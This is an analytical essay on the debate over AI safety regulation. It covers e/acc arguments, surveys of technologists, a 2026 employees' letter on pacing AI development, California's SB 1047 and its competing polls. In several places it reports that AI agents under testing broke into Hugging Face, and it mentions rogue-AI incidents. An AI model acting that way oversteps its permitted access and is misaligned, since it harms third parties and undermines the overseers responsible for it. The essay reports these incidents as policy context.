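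### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationists reach similar conclusions from physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he announced it on Twitter in May 2022, though people often date it to late that year. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders bonded while mocking AI safety advocates and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work.

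The founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). It begins with the theory that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and disperse energy well. Living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and civilisations with competitive markets do it better still. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should help this process along.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a description of what nature tends to do isn't a reason to want it. One commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to recycle her nutrients. Nobody would accept that reasoning. A commenter in the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says supporters of the movement answer that it is pointless to fight the universe. But if the outcome were inevitable,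 safety rules couldn't prevent it, and supporters would have no need to campaign against them.

The notes also make a better argument that doesn't depend on the physics. They argue that society is too complicated for officials to steer, because officials see only part of it and rely on simple models of what their rules will do, while markets try many things at once and keep what works. The notes cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more in fitness, to argue that heavy regulation slows progress by making everybody do the same thing.

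This is a good argument for letting many companies try different products, but it depends on failures staying local, so that the rest of the population survives. A company that fails in the market harms mostly its owners and staff, but one that accidentally helps to start a pandemic harms everyone, including its competitors.

The founders also disagree with most people about what would count as a disaster. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life," and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. He might consider it progress if machines replaced humans and built a greater civilisation. Andreessen doesn't appear to share this goal, since he describes technology and markets as working for humans, but he put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints."

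### Pro-technology writers who accept safeguards

Technology advocates disagree about AI rules. Andreessen is near one end of the range. He wrote in June 2023 that "we don't even need new laws" and that governments could ban particular uses if new dangers emerged. Thierer is less absolute. He prefers what he calls soft law, such as informal norms and voluntary agreements, but his 2023 study accepts that precaution may be necessary for applications that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

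The Breakthrough Journal essay goes further. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against environmentalists who predict catastrophe, and they are sceptical of attempts to put a probability on human extinction. But they think AI brings real risks that developers and governments must deal with. They worry most that governments, criminals and other groups will use AI as a weapon, noting that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage."

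The Persuasion essay, from July 2026, dismisses fears of runaway superintelligence as science fiction. But its author also wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful AI systems, which would be stricter than what many safety advocates ask for. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* similarly tells readers to keep saving for retirement but calls for regulation.

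Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *Let's talk about AI x-risk* that he doesn't lose sleep over the idea that AI would want or be able to doom humanity. In an interview with Wiblin, he recommends cheap, targeted safeguards and several imperfect layers of protection against biological attacks. He would also regulate AI companies as organisations instead of writing rules for individual models.

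Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good but considered AI unusually dangerous. He proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means developing technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than those that help attackers. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that if legal liability proved insufficient, governments might need a way to sharply cut the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

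These writers show that a person can want safety rules without believing that AI will kill everyone. This fits the polls, in which many more people supported regulation than saw a high risk of extinction. To refute the moderate position, opponents would therefore have to show that extinction, AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted bioweapons are all unlikely, or that the proposed rules wouldn't help.

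### Did events change the argument?

Andreessen and Thierer gave little sign of changing their minds after 2023. Thierer lists testimony against a Connecticut AI bill and a letter opposing one in Virginia among his writings from February 2025. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* the following month, he called the precautionary principle the "mother, may I" approach to policy. On January 1, 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued the podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* under the heading "Perennial." These sources all predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they don't show how either man responded to it.

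Some other technology enthusiasts changed their minds. The economist Noah Smith expects people to have plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI becomes vastly superhuman. But in March 2026 he told Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that he had raised his estimate of the probability of catastrophe tenfold, partly because of the rise of AI agents. He also argued that incidents of rogue AI lower the danger, presumably because a small accident prompts people to act before a large one. If so, correcting AI problems after they appear may work better than critics of that approach expect, at least while the accidents stay small.

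Much of what has happened in 2026 concerns the danger that Andreessen already accepted, which is that people with harmful aims will use AI. According to GZERO Media, Anthropic disclosed that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to create bioweapons. Existing laws didn't stop them from trying. It is hard to say whether testing before release would have made a difference, because even a thoroughly tested model can be misused.

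The events are harder to reconcile with Thierer's position. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experimentation should proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat." AI agents have now hacked a real company, which makes the threat concrete. A narrow requirement to test frontier models for hacking ability would therefore seem to meet his standard, although he might still prefer companies to do the testing voluntarily.

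## What technology founders and workers think of regulation

Andreessen's and Thierer's essays give only their own views, so they are weak evidence of what technologists in general believe. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed several hundred founders for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. The founders mostly favoured higher taxes on the rich but disliked regulation about as much as Republican donors did. Later polls and an open letter cover people who work in technology, whether or not they own the companies.

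### How the researchers found founders

The researchers drew a random sample of people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives in Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They tested questions on some of these people, wrote down their own predictions, and then contacted 4,245 others in February 2017. About 16% answered, and 603 remained after the researchers removed people who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital.

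For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 people who had donated to the Democratic or Republican parties, most of whom were also millionaires, and 1,636 members of the public from a volunteer panel. Nearly everyone answered in the same week, so different news can't explain the differences between the groups.

### Higher taxes and lighter regulation

In the 2016 election, 75% of the founders supported Hillary Clinton and 9% supported Donald Trump. Their views on most issues were consistent with that choice. Of the founders, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes, 96% supported same-sex marriage, and 82% supported gun control. In addition, 87% favoured free trade agreements and 56% wanted more immigration.

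Regulation was the exception. Among founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. Almost three-quarters wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. When the researchers averaged the answers about regulation on a scale from 0 to 1, founders were 0.15 points more conservative than ordinary Republicans and within 0.05 points of Republican donors.

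Respondents also chose among four combinations of policy. "Redistribute" here means taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

| Group | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
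| Democrats in the public | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| Republicans in the public | 29% | 35% | 9% | 27% |
| Millionaires in the public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

The two columns without tight regulation add up to 79% of founders, 62% of ordinary Republicans and 40% of ordinary Democrats. But a person can oppose "tight" regulation of business and still accept a few rules for dangerous products. Several questions in the regulation scale were about employment, and a founder's support for making it easier to fire people is a poor guide to their views on testing AI models for bioweapons risks.

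Few founders were libertarians in the full sense. Only 24% agreed that they would like a society in which government provided nothing but defence and policing. Among the public, 44% of Democrats agreed with the same statement, although 90% of Democrats had chosen an option that taxed the wealthy to pay for social programmes. At least a third of the Democrats surveyed therefore contradicted themselves, probably because people in volunteer panels often agree with whatever they are shown. The founders' answers were more consistent, and they suggest that opponents of AI rules are wrong if they assume most founders want a minimal state. Someone can want high taxes and also believe that technology should develop without prior control.

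### Self-interest or belief?

Technology founders might oppose regulation because it costs them money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked about cases in which the technology industry had nothing to gain.

A random half of each group said whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half said whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and about six in ten in each party thought the florists' was unfair. Founders were clearly defending a principle about prices, not just a technology company. But the florist question doesn't mention regulation, and someone can think the florists' prices are fair and still support government inspections of their shops.

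In another experiment, which did concern regulation, respondents rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that "government regulation of business does more harm than good." For some of them, the researchers replaced "business" with a particular industry. Naming the technology industry raised founders' agreement by 0.28 points and Democratic donors' by 0.46. If founders had mainly been protecting their own industry, their answers should have moved more than those of people with no stake in it.

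The founders' average answers were also fairly mild. They scored 2.61 on the statement about business in general, just above the midpoint of 2.5 and almost identical to the 2.58 of ordinary Democrats. Their average fell to about 2.1 for banks and 2.2 for drug companies, so they leaned towards thinking that regulating those industries did more good than harm.

The researchers then asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three areas of technology (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three other industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by about the same amount in both groups. This is further evidence that founders weren't simply protecting their own industry, although the researchers added the analysis after a reviewer suggested it.

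The results also show what founders wanted in absolute terms. If wanting less regulation scores 1, wanting the same amount scores 0.5, and wanting more scores 0, then for an average score *m*,

share wanting less − share wanting more = 2*m* − 1.

The published regression puts the founders' average at about 0.35 for the three technological areas, which means that founders who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by roughly 30 percentage points. They were still less keen on regulation than Democrats were. Much of this support may concern internet data, because people often want privacy rules. The average doesn't show how founders felt about self-driving cars alone.

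### What the experiments can't settle

The experiments make it hard to argue that founders oppose regulation only to protect the technology industry, but they don't rule out broader self-interest. Founders set prices and hire and fire people, so they benefit from a general rule that businesses may do as they like, even when the experiments' example is a flower shop. The researchers also couldn't assign beliefs at random, so they can't show that a belief in markets causes opposition to regulation.

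Among computer science students at Stanford University, who had not yet made money from technology, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60%. Only 39% of biology students did. People who go into technology may therefore hold these views before they have companies to protect, although some of the students were presumably hoping to start one. On labour unions, the computer science students resembled other Democrats rather than the founders, which suggests that running a company changes some opinions.

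Some of the opposition is probably sincere, though it could still be mistaken. Pointing to an investor's profits doesn't answer the investor's argument.

The founders answered these questions in 2017 and the students in 2018, years before ChatGPT appeared. The founder sample excludes anyone who first founded or ran a company after 2013, so it probably omits many of today's AI founders, and it includes investors only if they had also run companies. Some prominent founders have since moved to the right, so the 75% share that had backed Clinton may no longer describe founders well. Their dislike of tight regulation may have changed less, because it already resembled Republican opinion, but they may not apply their views on taxis and firing workers to AI systems that can hack other companies.

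### People who work in technology

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,000 Californians about a state bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and made them liable for some catastrophes (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). The question included arguments from both sides. Among people who said they worked in tech, 64% supported the bill and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% and 20% of everyone else.

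The Future of Life Institute (2024), which also promoted the poll, gave the tech workers' support special mention. It is a small subgroup, and the published tables don't state its size. The size can be estimated, because the overall result is an average of the two groups' results. On one question, 71% of tech workers, 51% of others and 53% of all respondents gave the same answer, so tech workers made up about

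(53 − 51) / (71 − 51) = 10%

of the weighted sample, or around 100 people. Rounding means the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. With the same loss of precision from weighting as the full poll, the margin of error on the 64% is roughly 16 points. A lead of 47 points is large enough to survive that, even if support was really below half, but the poll can't show that tech workers liked the bill more than other Californians did.

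Tech workers were less supportive than others of one central requirement, that companies test large models for the ability to cause catastrophes. When the AI Policy Institute asked about it, 60% of tech workers were in favour and 23% against, compared with 68% and 9% of others. Yet tech workers were much more supportive of a new state office that would check whether developers complied. The group was small, so either result could be partly chance. "Works in tech" also covers sales staff and accountants, and few of the tech workers polled can have been building frontier models.

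### Researchers who study AI

AI researchers know more about the technology than most tech workers do, and they are more optimistic about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom the Pew Research Center found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

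The experts' greater enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to have led them to oppose regulation. When Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public said not far enough. Another 21% of the experts were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about the government going too far.

One expert at a nonprofit told Pew that regulation should be limited so the country could compete, but also said that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild." This expert accepts part of the opponents' case but takes a view close to the moderate position.

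*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Working for a company may make experts trust companies more, or experts who already trust companies may be more likely to work for one.

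Pew drew its experts from conferences that included some on policy, social science and ethics, fields that may attract people who favour regulation. It left the answers unweighted because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like. The 56% describes the people who replied, and the true figure for AI researchers could be quite different.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that their capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development.

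The letter's signatories want to be able to slow down later. They do not ask for a pause, and the letter doesn't mention compulsory testing. Their view is related to the moderate position, particularly the idea that somebody should be able to shut a system down. But a person could sign the letter and still oppose a law on pre-release review.

More than 1,200 employees had signed by July 29, according to Fortune (2026), including senior figures such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's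 AI staff had signed. Most employees had not signed after a day, probably because some disagreed with the letter and others had not seen it or did not want to take a public position.

Signing the letter did not take much courage, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. According to The Hill, an earlier letter calling for protection for employees who criticise their companies over AI risks had only 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. The companies' approval may therefore explain the difference in numbers as much as any change in employees' beliefs does.

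The companies also have a reason to want a coordinated slowdown, because each would lose ground if it slowed down alone, but none would if they all slowed together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acting in their own interest produces a result that everyone likes less than cooperation. An engineer can therefore work hard on the next model and sincerely ask the government to make slowing down possible. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading companies' position, so their support for it is partly self-interested.

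The signatories want someone to be able to slow AI down, but they don't agree about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new tools won't become sprawling or excessive, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Another OpenAI employee, whom thezvi quotes, reassured "accelerationist followers" by opposing a halt to AI and promising to resist endless bureaucratic hurdles. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and doubts that AI will doom humanity, also signed.

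### Which technologists object

This evidence suggests that opposition to AI safety rules comes from particular groups of technologists rather than from technologists in general. Most of the AI experts surveyed by Pew worried more about too little regulation than too much, California's tech workers probably favoured a bill with binding duties, and senior people at the leading companies have asked the government to help control the pace of AI development. The founders in the 2017 survey were more hostile to regulation, but even they seem to have wanted more of it for some new technologies. The most prominent opponents are investors, some founders and libertarian scholars, whose views do not represent the industry's.

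The opponents do have some support within the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, about half of the people working in AI supported unrestricted development, though even more supported heavy regulation. Founders and employees may also differ because the rules would affect them differently. An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can support safety rules knowing that the company has lawyers and testing teams to handle compliance, while the founder of a ten-person company might have to do that work personally. The letter's signatories are well placed to judge how fast AI is advancing, but they know much less about what a rule would cost such a small company.

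## California's SB 1047: one bill, conflicting polls

One of the main questions in the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 was how much a safety law would cost small companies. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in August 2024 with votes from both parties, which Kohler and Klaus (2024) call a feat that Congress had not managed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Both sides published polls during the fight, and these put support for the bill anywhere from 28% to 80%.

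### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models." Until 2027, a model counted if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it on more data) also counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

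A model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, so cheaper computing would not have brought small companies under the law. At $1 per 10¹⁸ calculations, 10²⁶ calculations cost $100 million. If that price halved, a developer would need 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to reach $100 million. When the bill passed, $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model, according to The American Prospect.

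Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm." Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that did something criminal with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity counted too.

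Before release, the developer had to assess the model, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

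The bill therefore contained nearly everything in the moderate safety position, but it did not require companies to get government approval. Each developer would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, then sent the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of release.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. Fines were capped at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

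Legislators narrowed enforcement in August at Anthropic's request. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that this made the bill much less protective, because the attorney general could no longer sue before harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill's text is less clear, because it lists court orders separately from fines and does not attach the same condition to them. A judge might therefore have allowed an earlier lawsuit to make a company follow its safety duties.

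### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, thought the bill made a basic mistake by regulating AI technology instead of its applications. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he compares AI to an electric motor, whose maker can't control whether customers put it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz similarly told a16z that governments should focus on high-risk applications and malicious users.

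They are right about most of AI's harms. If a bank uses AI to turn down loan applicants unfairly, a regulator can deal with the bank, and testing the underlying model would reveal little about how the bank uses it.

Regulating applications of AI works less well for catastrophes. Someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and the developer may be the only law-abiding party who could have stopped them. There may also be no user. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no application to regulate.

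Ng's comparison also makes the developer's position look worse than it was. The final text required developers to take reasonable care. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer is more like a company that sells explosive chemicals than like a motor manufacturer. Governments often make such companies take precautions, even though nearly all their customers are farmers and miners.

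In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of free-market organisations objected that an early version of the bill would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. A later version required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Legislators then replaced that phrase with the older legal standard of reasonable care.

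Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a better objection in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that there were no standard tests to show whether a model could cause critical harm. She was wrong to say that developers would have to follow guidance that did not yet exist, at least under the final text, which only required them to consider it. But a developer can hardly be sure it has taken reasonable care if it doesn't know which tests a court will later consider adequate.

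Brookings replies that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care from AI developers, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputes this, noting that contracts between software companies and their customers often prevent negligence claims over purely financial losses. The bill also added fines and a public official to seek them. Its supporters can't easily claim both that it changed little and that public safety depended on it.

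### Open models and the off switch

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt people who share their models freely. Writing in Fortune, Li (2024) objected to the compulsory "kill switch" and argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker could delete it at any time.

Li had some grounds for concern when she wrote this in early August. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, even if the developer no longer controlled it. Brookings agrees that the wording was ambiguous. Legislators then limited the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer." Under the final text, a company that let people download its model did not have to be able to shut down the copies on their computers.

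Li also claimed that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable if anyone misused it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter that this didn't fit his understanding of the bill. The final text made developers liable for breaking its rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and not for every misuse of their models.

Even so, liability could have discouraged some companies from releasing open models. Brookings reports that people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that simply releasing a dangerous model for download was careless. Supporters of the bill would want companies to worry about that risk, since companies can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

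Large companies such as Meta would have had the most to worry about, since hobbyists and universities don't spend $100 million on training a model. But many hobbyists, researchers and start-ups depend on models that these companies release for free. Lofgren thought developers would respond to liability by no longer releasing these models. Ng, who wrote after the last amendments, adds that researchers need open models to find safety problems. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that promote open software, told Wiener they supported the aim of responsible AI but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

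Wiener thought the bill would encourage large developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), he cited the $10 million fine-tuning threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns. The threshold protects people who adapt a model, but it doesn't help them if the original developer decides not to release the model.

The strength of this objection depends on what tests would find. A company could release a model with little legal risk if tests showed that it gave little help with weapons. If it gave a lot of help, most people would not want it on the internet. The bill would have done the most damage to open models when tests were inconclusive, because lawyers would probably have advised companies against releasing even a harmless model.

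The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a modified copy covers a model fine-tuned with less than the threshold computing power, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove safeguards. The developer still had to consider such changes in its testing, so the mistake might not have mattered much in court.

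### Did the bill apply to start-ups?

Y Combinator, the start-up incubator, organised a letter against the bill, and more than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz claims in its own letter that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing as evidence start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and may train several models.

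The firm also warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings says this misreads the definition of a developer. The final text applied the safety duties only to whoever first trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above both thresholds, so a ten-person company that adapted a free model for dentists would have had no such duties.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, because the computing used to train AI was growing about fourfold annually. The firm overlooked the bill's dollar threshold, which would have excluded models that became cheap to train. But training budgets can grow much faster than inflation, so the bill would probably have reached more companies over time. Still, a start-up that could spend $100 million on one model could presumably afford legal help.

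Some opponents also said that developers could go to prison. An earlier version of the bill required company officers to sign safety statements under penalty of perjury. Brookings reports that Y Combinator promoted the claim that they could be jailed simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024) called such claims false and inflammatory. In California, perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Legislators removed the criminal penalty anyway.

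Andreessen Horowitz worried that lawyers would tell companies to protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger in these statements, and that the public would learn very little from them. The last amendments did not solve this, because the bill still required a senior officer to sign a yearly assessment of the harms a model might cause.

The bill could also have hurt start-ups indirectly. If a court had ordered a developer to shut down a model, every product that ran on it would have stopped working. This risk was probably small, since developers can also withdraw models for commercial reasons, and companies build products on those models anyway.

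### A federal matter?

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill while saying it supported federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, thought only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

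There are good reasons to prefer a federal law. A weapon made with the help of a Californian model could kill people anywhere, and companies would find it expensive to follow fifty different sets of rules. But no federal law was available in 2024. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also preferred federal rules but supported the bill because Congress was gridlocked (Bengio, 2024). The bill would have given way to any federal law that preempted it, and it required the state's audit rules to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies.

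Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate trade far more than it would benefit Californians. Because of the veto, no court ruled on this argument.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a letter to the state senate on September 29. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

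Newsom's point about small models is serious, because a model trained only on biological data might be cheap to build and still help someone design a pathogen. But his point supports a law that covers more developers, including small ones, while investors attacked the bill because they thought it already covered too many, so no amendment could have satisfied both him and them. Newsom might reply that a better law would regulate models by danger rather than size, but then somebody would have to test small models to find the dangerous ones.

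The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The duties applied to a model as a whole, but they concerned mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and harms of similar severity, so a company would not have had to prove anything about its chatbot's ability to suggest recipes.

Newsom's request for more evidence resembles Lofgren's objection. The newsletter writer thezvi, who supported the bill, replies that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it, and follow it. This reply is partly persuasive, because the bill let each developer choose its own tests and improve them as the science advanced. But the reply omits the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have required a judgement that the science may not yet support.

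Newsom still supported AI safety rules when he vetoed the bill, so the veto was not a victory for permissionless innovation. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted," and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

Opponents had lobbied Newsom hard. The American Prospect reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist whose birthday party he had attended during the pandemic, but this doesn't show that the lobbying changed his mind. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for vetoing the bill, which it said would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, responded with *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

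### Six polls in five months

Whether support looked overwhelming depended on the poll. The Chamber had paid for a survey that Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) summarised under the heading "46% oppose SB1047 compared to just 28% support." The bill's supporters had several polls of their own. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians repeatedly. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* covers its second survey, and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* covers one it wrote with a critic. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported the highest figure.

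| Poll (2024) | Sample | For | Against | Neutral, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not stated | not stated |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% |
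| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | about 13% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationally | 80% | not stated | not stated |

### Checking the questions against the bill

The Chamber misdescribed the bill in its question, telling respondents that it would create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models. The final text would have created a nine-member board inside an existing agency to approve that agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance, while developers wrote their own safety protocols. An earlier version did include a new division to oversee developers, so the Chamber had some basis for mentioning an agency in early August, but it greatly exaggerated the agency's role.

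The question was more misleading about fines. Respondents read that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats." The bill's safety duties applied only to companies that spent enough to cross its thresholds. A first fine could not exceed 10% of a model's computing cost, so a company would have needed to spend $200 million on computing to risk a first fine of $20 million. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. The penalties were in the bill, but the question applied them to companies that the bill exempted.

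The Chamber gave respondents only the opponents' argument, that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. It never mentioned safety tests or catastrophes. Just beforehand, it had told them that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs within five years in California, which then had about 18 million jobs.

Supporters' polls had faults too. David Binder Research accurately described the bill's main duties, which were to test powerful models and add reasonable safeguards, but left out opponents' objections. It also mentioned shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. Support rose from 77% to 82% after respondents heard more about the bill's main provisions. The press release for the YouGov poll doesn't include the question, so the 80% figure is weak evidence. Most of that poll's respondents also lived outside California.

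The AI Policy Institute's July question fairly summarised two major provisions, safety tests and liability, but left out the $100 million threshold, which might have reassured people who worried about start-ups.

The September question was the most complete. Respondents read that developers of large AI models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance, and that the attorney general could sue over violations. They also read that a new state board would "regulate these AI models," which somewhat overstates the board's role. The question left out the cost threshold and the limits on fines, so it probably made the bill sound broader than it was. It also did not mention that the bill might eliminate jobs or drive companies out of the state.

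### Explaining the 34-point gap

Support was 28% in the Chamber's poll and 62% in the joint one. The Chamber's poll found 21 points more opposition and about 13 points more neutral responses, which together account for the 34-point difference.

Changes in opinion over the month between the polls can't explain much of the 34-point gap. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support only a few days before the Chamber began its interviews, and it seems very unlikely that more than a third of voters then changed their minds and changed them back by September. The gap is also too large to be due to chance, since the published margins of error are 3.1 and 3.5 points. Both pollsters interviewed people online, and although their samples may have differed in quality, the difference would have to be extraordinary to produce a gap this large.

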